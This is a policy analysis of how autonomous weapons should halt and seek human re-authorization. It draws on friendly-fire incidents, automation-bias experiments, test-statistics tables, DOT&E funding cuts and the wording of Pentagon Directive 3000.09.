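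The strike group's lawyer was the first person on its staff to see a serious problem, after noticing friendly markings on a track labeled as a missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain ordered a cease-fire. A report of friendly fire should immediately lock every autonomous weapon in the group, without waiting for a person to check whether the report is true.

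In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of 28 air defense systems, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that decades of automation have left operators with too little time, information and understanding to exercise real control, and that militaries have come to accept this diminished role as normal. Accidents involving these systems support their account of how control fails, but we can't tell from accidents how often it fails, because nobody opens an inquiry when a crew correctly holds fire.

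Hawley is nearly as pessimistic, and calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system an unreasonable expectation. Hawley's main concern is vigilance, which a general summed up as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." That concern applies less to re-authorization, because an automatic halt spares the operator from having to notice the anomaly. But the operator still has to understand the anomaly from scratch.

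### Experiments on trust in machine advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which a total of 558 people played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then one of the images again without its mark, and had to decide whether to fire. A robot then gave random advice, and they could change their answer. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision about six times in ten. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

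Participants had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, so this result is evidence that the common suggestion to ask operators for their own judgment before showing them the software's label does not provide enough protection. If the operator in the invented case reversed six in ten correct refusals after seeing a confident "tank," the refusal rate for genuine anomalies would fall from 80 to 32 percent, and the operator would let the weapon continue after about seven of the ten anomalies.

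That is probably too pessimistic. The participants were not trained operators, and they were relying on a fleeting memory, so they had some reason to defer to a robot that might remember better. An operator with a clear image on the screen has more information. But the result is still a reason to worry about blurred images and long shifts.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice from a human or an AI system before giving a final answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among those who knew the most.

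This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators more trusting. The study can't establish that, because it compared people who already differed in knowledge and didn't train anyone. But the suggestion fits Hawley's experience with Patriot, where brief training produced crews who trusted the system too much.

### What the remedies would change

The table shows the effect of several remedies on the hypothetical hour. Except where noted, the operator still refuses 80 percent of genuine anomalies and 10 percent of false alarms.

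| Arrangement | Anomalies that continue, of 10 | Ordinary observations refused | Requests per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One operator | 2.4 | 5 | 59 |
| The operator refuses every request | 0.5 | 49.5 | 59 |
| Two operators must both approve, with independent errors | 0.9 | 9.4 | 59 each |
| Higher threshold on the same detector (1% false alarms) | 3.4 | 1 | 18 |
| Better detector (95% caught, 1% false alarms) | 2.4 | 1 | 19 |

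An operator who refuses every request gives up only 49.5 of 990 ordinary observations, or 5 percent, provided the aircraft can go on to search for other targets. Operators of loitering aircraft can therefore refuse whenever they are unsure and lose little. A missing answer already counts as a refusal, but that doesn't stop an operator from approving out of habit, so the control station should also make approval take more effort than refusal, for instance by asking for a reason only when the operator approves. Commanders should put in writing that they will not criticize a refusal made in good faith.

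The Tornado shootdown supports this default, since waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. The Air Force's later restriction on Patriot shows the default's limit, because the crew of a ship or battery under attack can't decline an engagement and look for another target.

### Reasons and independent evidence

A re-authorization request should include the trigger that caused the halt and what the operator needs to check. "This vehicle has tracks but no turret" gives the operator much more to judge than "Novelty score 0.91", if the software can produce such descriptions reliably. If the software that labeled the vehicle also writes the explanation, the explanation may repeat any labeling error.

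The screen should show whether each source of information is working, because the Gettysburg's crew could not judge what a missing IFF reply meant. Suppose, for illustration, that enemies never reply and friendly aircraft reply 98 percent of the time. A missing reply is 50 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. If a fault lowers the friendly reply rate to 50 percent, it is only twice as likely. With thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile, as in Iraq, a missing reply would be weak evidence by itself even if the system worked. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq, and that training exercises had already revealed the problem.

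A source that the weapon does not use is even better. It could be a second aircraft with a different sensor, a current list of friendly positions, or an observer on the ground. The Saratoga's missile operators had no such source and could only trust what a colleague told them. Having several sources does not guarantee a correct decision, as Ramos (2026) shows in *We Shot the Wrong People*. As a platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos approved an engagement after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's position. The platoon engaged the wrong location, and two American soldiers were wounded.

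Ramos thinks software that flags contradictions between sensor feeds might have changed the outcome. This is one person's account of one firefight, and in it every input agreed, so it is unclear what the software would have flagged. The idea is still sound for a control station, which should search for evidence against the attack and show the operator any it finds, since a tired person is unlikely to look for it.

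### A second person

Two operators who make independent mistakes would both approve continuing after only 4 percent of the genuine anomalies that cause a halt, compared with 20 percent for one operator. The number of genuine anomalies after which the weapon continues would fall from 2.4 to 0.9, and the detector would have missed most of the remaining 0.9.

It is hard to make the two reviewers' judgments independent. People who look at the same image and label will often make the same mistake, and a junior operator may hesitate to contradict a senior one. If the second reviewer caught only a quarter of the first one's bad approvals, 1.9 anomalies would still continue. The Gettysburg had many potential second reviewers, but they made almost no difference.

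The second operator should therefore answer without seeing the first operator's answer, ideally using different information, and either one's refusal should be final. But if both operators review every request, the second cannot help shorten the queue. A reasonable compromise is to require both for the triggers with the worst consequences, such as a possible ambulance, and let either one handle the rest.

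### Test requests

Airports insert fictitious images of weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert. A control station could do the same with false requests that the operator ought to refuse. Laboratory evidence suggests that this should help, because people are more likely to find what they see regularly. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a target and found that they missed 7 percent of targets when half the images had one, but 30 percent when only one in 100 did.

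Adding five test requests an hour would raise the share of requests that deserve a refusal from 16 to 23 percent, but it would also raise the operator's workload from 74 to 80 percent of the hour and the mean delay from 171 to 225 seconds. Tests are therefore much easier to add after false alarms have been reduced.

The Saratoga accident is a reason to be careful with test requests. Approving a test must not release a real weapon, and an operator who suspects that a real request is a test may answer it carelessly. The software should discard the answer to every test before it can reach an aircraft, then immediately tell the operator that the request was a test.

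### Fewer false alarms and better operators

Raising the detector's threshold cuts the number of requests, but the detector then misses more anomalies, so with the same operator 3.4 would continue instead of 2.4. The change is worthwhile only if the lighter workload makes the operator careful enough to refuse about 92 percent of genuine anomalies, up from 80 percent. This is plausible, since the operator would have more time for each request and about half of the halts would be genuine, but a program would have to measure it. A detector that raises fewer false alarms without missing more anomalies would avoid this drawback, though building one is harder than changing a setting.

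Training has a mixed record. After 2003, the Army taught Patriot crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were still too short, that the Army moved people on before they became experts, and that crews still made the same kinds of mistakes in tests, especially when events departed from the script. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, also found that Patriot's complexity had exceeded its operators' capabilities and training. Hawley recommends practice on "tough cases" instead of rote drills. For re-authorization, that means practicing with realistic requests that should be refused even though the system assigns its label high confidence and the commander is impatient.

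Better training can't make up for a badly designed system. *Machine Failing* (2024) reports that the Navy first blamed the crew for a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on the USS John McCain, but later investigations pointed to the ship's navigation software. The Navy has treated the Gettysburg shootdown as a problem of both training and system design. TWZ reports that the Navy started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the combat system that the Gettysburg shares with other warships, after finding that the IFF problem was not limited to cruisers.

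## Testing whether the halt and the approval work

The Navy learned how widespread the Gettysburg's IFF problem was only after the shootdown. A test program should find such faults on a range. Tests of re-authorization have to cover the whole sequence, because errors at each stage add up. If the halt misses 5 percent of anomalies and the operator wrongly approves 5 percent of the rest, the weapon continues after nearly 10 percent of anomalies.

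The table sets out a test program for the ten aircraft in the invented case. The pass marks are also invented, and testers should set their own before the first trial.

| Step | What testers measure | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inject each listed trigger | Missed events and time to a safe state | Under 5% missed for each trigger, weapons locked within a second of the trigger condition |
| Fly with nothing wrong | False alarms | At most 10 an hour |
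| Stage events not on the list | Wrong attacks before anything halts the aircraft | Never more than two per aircraft |
| Cut and delay the link | Attacks without a valid approval | None |
| Halt all ten aircraft at once | Time to the last answer | Three minutes |
| Give operators requests with known answers | Wrong approvals and needless refusals | Under 5% and under 10% |
| Fly full missions | Engagements lost to needless halts | Under 3% of ordinary observations |

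### Injecting the listed triggers

Testers start by making each event on the list happen. For the navigation trigger, they feed the aircraft a satellite position that drifts away from the motion sensors' position. For the ambulance trigger, they park a mock ambulance beside a target. They should also test values just above and below the limits. A 110 m gap between the two navigation positions for six seconds should halt the aircraft, but 90 m for six seconds or 110 m for four should not.

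The time to a safe state runs from when the trigger condition is met until the lock on the weapon release has closed and the aircraft has settled into its fallback. Testers should time the lock with their own instruments, because the software's log records only the commands it issued. In some trials they should first crash the targeting computer, because the halt must also work when that computer has failed.

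Frequent false alarms are easy to measure. If a detector raises about 50 an hour, one hour of ordinary flying gives an estimate accurate to within about 14. Missed anomalies take much longer to measure because testers have to stage each one.

### How many trials are enough

If a trigger misses a share p of events, the probability that it gets through n independent trials without a miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ

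If the miss rate is 5 percent, the chance of seeing no misses in 59 trials is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. Testers who see no misses in 59 trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound at that confidence level after n trials without a miss is 3/n, so after 300 such trials it is about 1 percent.

A test can also allow a few misses if it is longer:

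| Misses allowed | Trials to show under 5% | Trials to show under 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Testers have to choose a row in advance. If they plan 59 trials but are willing to extend the test to 93 after one miss, a trigger with a 5 percent miss rate has a 7.5 percent chance of passing. If engineers repair the trigger after a miss, the count starts again from zero.

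Good equipment can also easily fail a short test. A trigger that misses only 1 percent of events has a 45 percent chance of failing the 59-trial test and a 24 percent chance of failing the 93-trial one. The detector in the invented case, which misses exactly 5 percent, would fail either test about 19 times in 20. A developer who has to demonstrate a miss rate under 5 percent needs a detector whose actual rate is considerably lower.

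The sample list has 11 triggers. If each trigger missed 5 percent of events, there would be a 42 percent chance that at least one passed its 59 trials by luck. To keep that chance down to 5 percent, testers need 106 trials of each trigger without a miss, or 1,166 in total.

All of this assumes the trials are independent, but ten trials on one flight share the same weather, camera and crew. If 300 trials come from 30 such flights and results within a flight have a correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much information as 81 independent trials, and the bound is nearly 4 percent instead of 1 percent.

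The bound also applies only to the kinds of event that testers tried. Fifty-nine trials without a miss, all with an ambulance parked in open desert at noon, are almost no evidence about the miss rate for an ambulance under trees at dusk. Testers should list the conditions the commander expects to approve, such as terrain, light, viewing angle and season, and draw their trials at random from the combinations. The bound then applies to that mixture as a whole, although the miss rate for one combination could still be much higher.

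### Events that are not on the list

A separate team should invent the surprises and keep them secret from the developers. It might stage a tracked excavator, a tank with an improvised roof, smoke drifting across the camera, or a convoy that stops to let people out.

It is more useful to publish the list of surprises, with the number of wrong attacks the aircraft made in each before something stopped it, than the percentage of surprises that caused a halt. The percentage would mean little, because even 59 halts in 59 surprises would bound the miss rate only for the kinds of surprise the team thinks of. A team that thinks mostly about vehicles would not have found the fault that shut down the F-22s' computers at the date line. In the invented case, the cap of two strikes should limit the damage even when every detector fails.

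Once the developers have seen a surprise event and written a trigger for it, it belongs with the listed events, and the team has to think of a new surprise.

### Broken links and simultaneous halts

Testers should cut the link between the operator and the aircraft before the halt, after the request for approval, and after the operator approves but before the approval arrives. They should also break the link in one direction only, so that the aircraft can receive messages but not send them. They should test delays as thoroughly as cuts. An approval that expires after 30 seconds should have no effect if it arrives after 40, or if an enemy records it and sends it again. The system should fail the test if it makes even one attack without a valid approval.

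Realistic jamming is difficult to arrange because it can disrupt civilian users of the same frequencies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a defense policy bill, would require the Pentagon to set up test corridors for small drones and to identify the equipment needed to simulate degraded communications and satellite navigation there, along with any legal obstacles to jamming. As the House committee reported it, the bill would also require the Navy's unmanned vessels to be able to operate without communications. This would make trials under jamming more important, because a vessel without a link can't request re-authorization.

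Next, testers halt all ten aircraft within a minute and measure how long the last answer takes. They also check that the aircraft keep their separate altitudes, and that two triggers on one aircraft don't start conflicting fallbacks. The 11 triggers make 55 pairs, which would require 3,245 trials at 59 trials a pair. Testers therefore have to run most of the trials in simulation and fly only the pairs that look dangerous.

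### Testing the operators

Trained operators should then answer requests to which the testers already know the right answer. Commanders and lawyers have to agree on those answers beforehand. If they can't agree on a case, testers should score it separately.

A test should include bad requests, meaning those the operator ought to refuse, at the rate expected in service. In the invented hour, that is 9.5 of the 59 requests. At that rate, an operator needs more than six hours to see 59 bad requests, the number required to show a wrong-approval rate below 5 percent. Making half of the requests bad would shorten the test, but it would also make operators look better than they are, because people find rare targets less reliably than common ones.

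The careful operator described earlier, who approves a fifth of bad requests, would almost certainly fail this test. If a program intends to accept a rate like that, it should state the rate openly. Testers also need many operators, because 59 answers from one person show only how that person performs. They should run some sessions late in a shift, with an impatient commander on the radio and a wrong label marked high-confidence on the screen. After each approval, they can ask the operator what the aircraft will do next, which would expose a misunderstanding like the Patriot director's.

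The last tests are full missions with dummy weapons. Testers fly comparable missions, some with the triggers active and some with them only recording, and compare the number of engagements. In the invented case, under the earlier assumptions, the weapon would lose about 12 of the 49.5 false-alarm targets to delay and about four more to needless refusals, together 1.6 percent of the ordinary observations.

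### Simulation and retesting

Simulation makes it practical to run many trials and to include events too dangerous to stage, such as a missile flying toward real people. But 100,000 simulated trials without a miss put the miss rate below 0.003 percent only in the simulated world, where programmers chose the fog, decoys and sensor faults. Rainey and colleagues, for example, tested radar networks that were much less accurate on real images than on simulated ones.

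Testers can check a simulator by running the same few dozen cases in it and in the air. If the results often differ, the simulator's totals are unreliable. Even a poor simulator is useful for finding failures, since engineers can try to reproduce each one on the range to see whether it is real.

Testers should run new trials after every software change, as the Department of Defense directive also requires in general terms. A retrained network can lose an ability that the old one had, even if its average score rises, so testers should compare the versions event by event. They should also replace some of the test images each time, because developers gradually tune their software to images they have seen.

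Repeating 1,166 live trials after every monthly update is unrealistic, which is a practical reason to keep the weapon lock separate from the targeting software. If the lock and its monitor have not changed, most of their earlier test results still apply, and testers can concentrate on the detector and a smaller set of whole-system trials.

### Closing a halt

Even when an operator lets a halted aircraft continue, someone has to preserve the evidence, find out why it halted, decide whether other aircraft with the same software must stop, and set conditions for returning to service.

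Aviation has long experience with each of these steps. US rules require an aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage, recordings and maintenance records after an accident until investigators take or release them. But when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the accident. A weapon should therefore copy its images, trigger values, software version and the operator's answer to protected memory as soon as it halts, before anyone can restart it.

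The day after that accident, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel, without waiting to learn the cause. Less than three weeks later it approved an inspection procedure, and each aircraft could fly again once it passed.

The FAA had been slower in 2018. After a 737 MAX 8 crashed in Indonesia, it told pilots how to respond to the suspected fault and let the type keep flying. Another crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft in the United States for 20 months. It returned with new flight control software, new pilot training and a check flight for each aircraft. The standby order after the 2003 Tornado shootdown was a similar half measure, and a second Patriot accident followed within two weeks.

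For weapons, the sensible default is to stop every system that might share a serious fault until somebody can rule the fault out. But troops may depend on the weapon, whereas grounding an airliner costs only money, so a partial return to service can help. A section of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would keep pilot trainees out of the T-7 training jet pending tests and corrective actions. The ten aircraft could similarly return as semi-autonomous weapons, with an operator selecting each target, while engineers look for the cause. The same restriction would suit a fault that engineers can never explain.

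Nobody can investigate 59 halts an hour in this way, so the procedure has to depend on what happened:

| Event | Who closes it | Do sister aircraft stop? | Return to service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarm, or an anomaly the operator refused | The operator | No | At once, with analysts reviewing a sample |
| Fault in one aircraft, such as a fogged lens | A maintenance engineer | Only if they show it too | After repair and a ground check |
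| A listed event that caused no halt | A safety board | Yes, all with the same software | After a fix and a full set of new trials |
| An attack without valid approval or on a wrong target | Investigators from outside the unit | Yes | After a cause, a fix, new trials and a senior commander's signature |

### Who tests in the United States

The armed services run most operational tests, and DOT&E oversees them. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, according to an August 2026 letter from members of the armed services committees (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Its director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

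In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He justified them by saying that it performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the fielding of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, reports that the cuts reduced authorized civilian positions from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, before the number rose to 45 by January 2026. The committee members' letter, also citing GAO, gives a starting figure of 126. The number of weapons programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173.

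The letter quotes GAO's finding that some of the remaining staff were assigned programs in fields they did not know. Staff also lost access to the central store of test data for about two months. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on one of the Pentagon's fast-track purchasing routes. An autonomous weapon bought that way could easily reach troops without the office's scrutiny.

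The April 2026 budget request would cut the office's account by two thirds. The figures are in millions of dollars and come from the Department of War's (the Pentagon's secondary name) *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

| Budget line | Enacted for 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational test and evaluation | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live fire test and evaluation | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| Operational test activities and analyses | 76.5 | 0 |
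| Total | 336.1 | 112.4 |

The largest cut is to live fire testing, which concerns how weapons and vehicles withstand and cause damage. The main operational testing budget line falls by a third, which is still a large reduction for an office that would have more to do under a Senate committee's version of the defense policy bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that this version would make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses.

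In its 2026 spending agreement, Congress had already resisted the cuts by providing about $18 million more for testing than the White House had requested, and had expressed concern about the staff losses, according to ArcaMax. The 2026 defense policy law also requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job.

Congress had not decided what to do for 2027 by early December 2026. The House passed its policy bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate's version failed to reach the floor, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026). The House committee's text would require enough senior deputy directors to supervise the office's work. The money comes from a separate spending bill, which was still a committee draft in mid-November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). A stopgap law was funding the government, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to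 the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), which would extend that law, contains no full-year defense spending bill. Stopgap laws usually keep spending near the previous year's level, so the requested cut was probably not yet in force.

### What the public can see

There is little public evidence on the complete sequence of halt and approval. Rainey and colleagues tested detectors on radar images, and Holbrook and colleagues tested how volunteers respond to a robot's advice about whether to fire, but neither study tested a weapon's halt and its operator's approval together. The military may have run such tests and classified the results. Much of what outsiders know about the Navy's 2025 drone boat trials comes from internal reports and videos that journalists obtained.

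DOT&E's unclassified annual reports used to be an obvious place to look for test results. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had removed all of them from DOT&E's website by July 31, 2026. Anyone who has to judge a particular weapon should therefore ask its program office for the raw counts of trials and misses for each trigger, the test conditions, the software version used, and what happened in every miss.

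## How the Pentagon's weapons directive handles re-authorization

US policy has included a form of re-authorization since 2012. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the limits its users intended must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement." Anyone drafting a rule from that sentence would still have to specify which events trigger it, how much time is allowed, and who responds.

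### The update due in September 2026

The White House memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive. As of early December, neither a new text nor a statement on whether the Pentagon met the deadline appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have updated the directive without releasing the new text. Almost three weeks after the deadline, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described a senior review at the same two points as in the January 2023 edition of the directive. The 2023 edition is the latest one outsiders can read, but a drafter should ask the Pentagon whether it still applies before citing it.

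The memorandum could lead a new edition of the directive to either encourage or discourage halts. It calls for AI that is controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed." A halt followed by a human decision fits this well. But the memorandum also calls for robustness, defined as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions." A weapon that stops when it leaves those conditions is not robust in this sense. The memorandum also promised a classified annex by the same deadline, so part of the new policy may never be public.

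Recent political developments suggest that the rules may loosen. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which, according to the Arms Control Association, implied that the Pentagon would reassess earlier restraints. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes concern among congressional Democrats that the administration wants to undermine safety protocols and human input. Senator Gallego sent Hegseth six questions about the update, including whether adversaries might use accidents with autonomous weapons to get US forces shut out of allied territory. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Gallego wanted answers by June 26. He did not ask directly whether the update will keep the terminate-or-ask clause.

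### How the clause changed in 2023

Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) calls the 2023 edition the first major policy update since then. The terminate-or-ask clause changed in three relevant ways.

| | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on the engagement | Time | Time, area, and other relevant environmental and operational constraints |
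| If the weapon can't keep to them | Terminate, or "seek" more operator input | Terminate, or "obtain" more operator input |
| What testing and training must achieve | They "will ensure" this | They will provide "sufficient confidence" in this |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters most for re-authorization. A weapon that requests input, receives no reply for ten seconds and then attacks has sought input but not obtained it. Under the 2023 wording, a missing answer therefore means the weapon may not continue. A manufacturer could have argued that the 2012 wording allowed a jammed weapon to continue once it had sent the request.

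Changing "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" weakens the clause but makes it more realistic, since no number of trials can ensure that a weapon will always halt. The directive does not define sufficient confidence, so one program could accept a miss rate below 5 percent while another required 1 percent.

The 2012 edition also referred to a "human operator," and the Department of Defense dropped the word "human" in 2023. The change makes no difference, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

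### What the clause would halt

The clause applies when a weapon is unable to complete an engagement within its limits. It does not cover doubt about whether the engagement should happen. An aircraft that can strike an armored vehicle within the set time and area is able to complete the engagement, even if an ambulance is parked beside the vehicle. The clause would stop the aircraft only if someone had made the absence of ambulances one of the "operational constraints."

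Applied to the sample triggers for the ten aircraft, the two wordings would probably work like this:

| Trigger | 2012 clause | 2023 clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A strike would land after the hour ends | Covers it | Covers it |
| The aircraft or its target is near the edge of the box | No | Covers it if the strike would fall outside |
| Satellite and motion-sensor positions disagree | No | Arguable, because the aircraft can't tell whether it is inside |
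| Two strikes by one aircraft, or three by the group in five minutes | No | Only if the commander sets these limits |
| No contact for 60 seconds | No | Only if the commander makes contact a condition |
| Unfamiliar vehicle or changed label | No | Only if the approval sets limits on these |
| Ambulance or apparently unarmed person nearby | No | Only if the approval rules these out |
| New rules of engagement | No | Arguable, because the commander's intentions have changed |
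| The operator or an observer sees something unexpected | No | No, so the operator has to intervene |

In practice, the 2023 clause covers whatever the commander and engineers have written down, so it needs a trigger list to have much effect. A more generous reading is possible because the limits must be "consistent with commander and operator intentions," and no commander intends to hit an ambulance, but a weapon can't measure intentions.

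Even then, the clause is too permissive for a re-authorization rule, because "additional operator input" need not be a decision to attack. For example, an operator who corrects an aircraft's position has supplied input without being asked whether the attack should go ahead.

Terminating an engagement may also leave the weapon free to attack other targets. The directive's glossary does not define "engagement" by itself, but it describes an unintended engagement as a use of force against people or objects that nobody meant to target. If each target is a separate engagement, an aircraft with a fogged lens could break off its attack on one vehicle and immediately attack the next using the same lens, while complying with the clause each time. A specification should require the weapon itself to stay locked until a person has dealt with the cause of the problem.

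The choice between terminating the engagement and requesting re-authorization is more useful. A missile that can't send a request can comply by turning aside, and a designer who doesn't trust the communications link can have the weapon always abort instead of sending a request.

### The senior review

Three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, unless it qualifies for an exemption or a waiver. In major programs, formal development starts at Milestone B, a fixed decision point in Pentagon purchasing. In other programs, it starts after the preliminary design review, so much prototype work can come before the first approval. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, not for tests, exercises or experiments.

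| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approvers | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that the system, training and doctrine allow it |
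| Limits on the engagement | The design keeps to them, or else terminates or asks | Not on the list |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and the planned use account for them | Not on the list |
| Failures | The design minimizes them | Safeguards and a monitoring regime are in place |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
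| Operators | Not on the list | They have training, clear displays, and clear procedures for deactivation |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles | Use will follow the principles |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The terminate-or-ask clause is on the list for weapons that exist only as designs, but not on the fielding list, which applies once there is a weapon to test. Two items on the fielding list come closest to replacing it. The first is a monitoring regime that must "identify and address" changes in the environment, the data and the weapon's use that could contribute to failures. Analysts at a base who read the logs once a month could arguably satisfy that requirement without stopping an attack in progress. The second is a set of deactivation procedures, which amount to an off switch and help only if someone notices the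 problem.

The clause also appears in the directive's general policy, which binds every weapon in service, and testing has to provide confidence that a weapon complies with it. A fielded weapon therefore still has to terminate the engagement or ask for operator input, but no senior official has to confirm that the finished weapon does so. The Department of Defense's 2012 lists had the same gap. The 2023 edition added the monitoring regime and the test of quick reprogramming to the fielding list but still left the clause out.

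The Pentagon could easily close this gap by adding a requirement to the fielding list that tests have demonstrated the halt. The file that the three officials receive would also have to include the number of trials and misses for each trigger.

### New approval for a changed design

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This review is also a kind of re-authorization, but it applies to the weapon's design rather than to an engagement. Officials in Washington make one decision for every copy of the weapon, probably over weeks or months, whereas an operator responding to a halted aircraft decides on one attack in less than a minute.

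An operator can't authorize a use beyond what the senior officials approved. Under the directive, combatant commanders, who run US operations around the world, must use each weapon in keeping with its design, testing and approval. Suppose the officials approved the ten aircraft for open desert, and one halts because it has followed a vehicle into a town. An operator who answers "continue" has provided additional input, but the aircraft would then attack in an environment the officials hadn't approved. A specification should therefore mark the triggers after which no operator may let the weapon continue.

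Halts can also show when a design needs a new review. The directive requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's design or environment that call for more testing. If the aircraft move to a new region and their halts rise from 59 an hour to 200, the environment has probably changed enough to call for more testing. A program could set the halt rate at which the weapon has to go back to the senior officials for review.

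It is much harder to decide when retrained software differs "substantially," a term the directive doesn't define. Wood and Hamilton point out that small changes to a dataset can alter a model's behavior in ways that are hard to trace, and that testing one version can take longer than developing the next. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense firms so that evidence for the review builds up during development. They argue that reducing bureaucracy would not solve the problem.

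The proposal should get better evidence to the reviewers sooner. But a company could ignore the advisers, and the proposal does not define which changes are substantial. One workable rule would require another senior review if a new version misses, in testing, a type of event that the old version caught. This would be strict, but easier to apply than a judgment about how different two neural networks are.

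### Weapons that skip the senior review

Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review, and the 2023 edition expanded the list.

| Weapon and use | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Exempt | Exempt if it has no autonomous mode |
| Supervised weapon defending a base with people in it | Exempt | Exempt, even if the weapon is somewhere else on the network |
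| Supervised weapon defending a crewed ship or vehicle | Exempt if it is on board | Exempt on board or through a network |
| Supervised weapon defending deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels | Needs review | Exempt |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some electronic attack | Exempt | Exempt |

For bases and crewed platforms, the exemption covers only local defense against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers, which suits a gun like Phalanx. The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles has no such condition. It covers "materiel targets," which could arguably include a crewed boat approaching a drone boat, even though an operator might have several minutes to decide whether to fire on it. An exemption limited to shooting down missiles, shells and drones would have been easier to justify.

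These weapons are exempt from the review but not from the general policy, so they still have to end the engagement or ask an operator for input when they can't stay within their limits. In most cases, that would not stop a gun from firing during a missile attack, because a gun firing in the right sector at the right kind of target is within its limits. The services also have to test these weapons, and Pentagon purchasing rules are supposed to require a document, both before development and before fielding, explaining why each one is exempt.

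The 2023 edition of the directive dropped one explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons. The 2012 edition required those on uncrewed platforms to be unable to choose and attack new targets by themselves if communications failed. In effect, a lost link triggered a set fallback. Under the 2023 edition, a drone that starts choosing targets when an enemy jams it has an autonomous mode and therefore needs the senior review. The practical difference is small unless the program's staff fail to recognize that mode as autonomous.

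Officials face pressure to approve counter-drone weapons faster. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth, in a memo dated November 5, 2026, told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. The memo concerns requests to buy and use the weapons, not halts during an engagement. But if commanders took the same approach to halted weapons, refusals to re-authorize would be recorded as risks while hasty approvals would not, and operators would soon learn that approving was safer for them.

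### The urgent-need waiver

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need." The 2012 edition listed the three reviewers who could request a waiver, joined by "and," so it was unclear whether one of them could request it alone. The 2023 edition lists four officials joined by "or," so any one of them can request it. It sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require anyone to publish it.

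The 2012 edition also barred the Deputy Secretary from waiving the legal review. The 2023 waiver has no such exception, but this probably matters less than it seems, because the services have to conduct legal reviews under a separate paragraph that the waiver doesn't cover. Wood and Hamilton add that the Pentagon has reviewed weapons under the law of war since 1974, and that another directive now requires these reviews.

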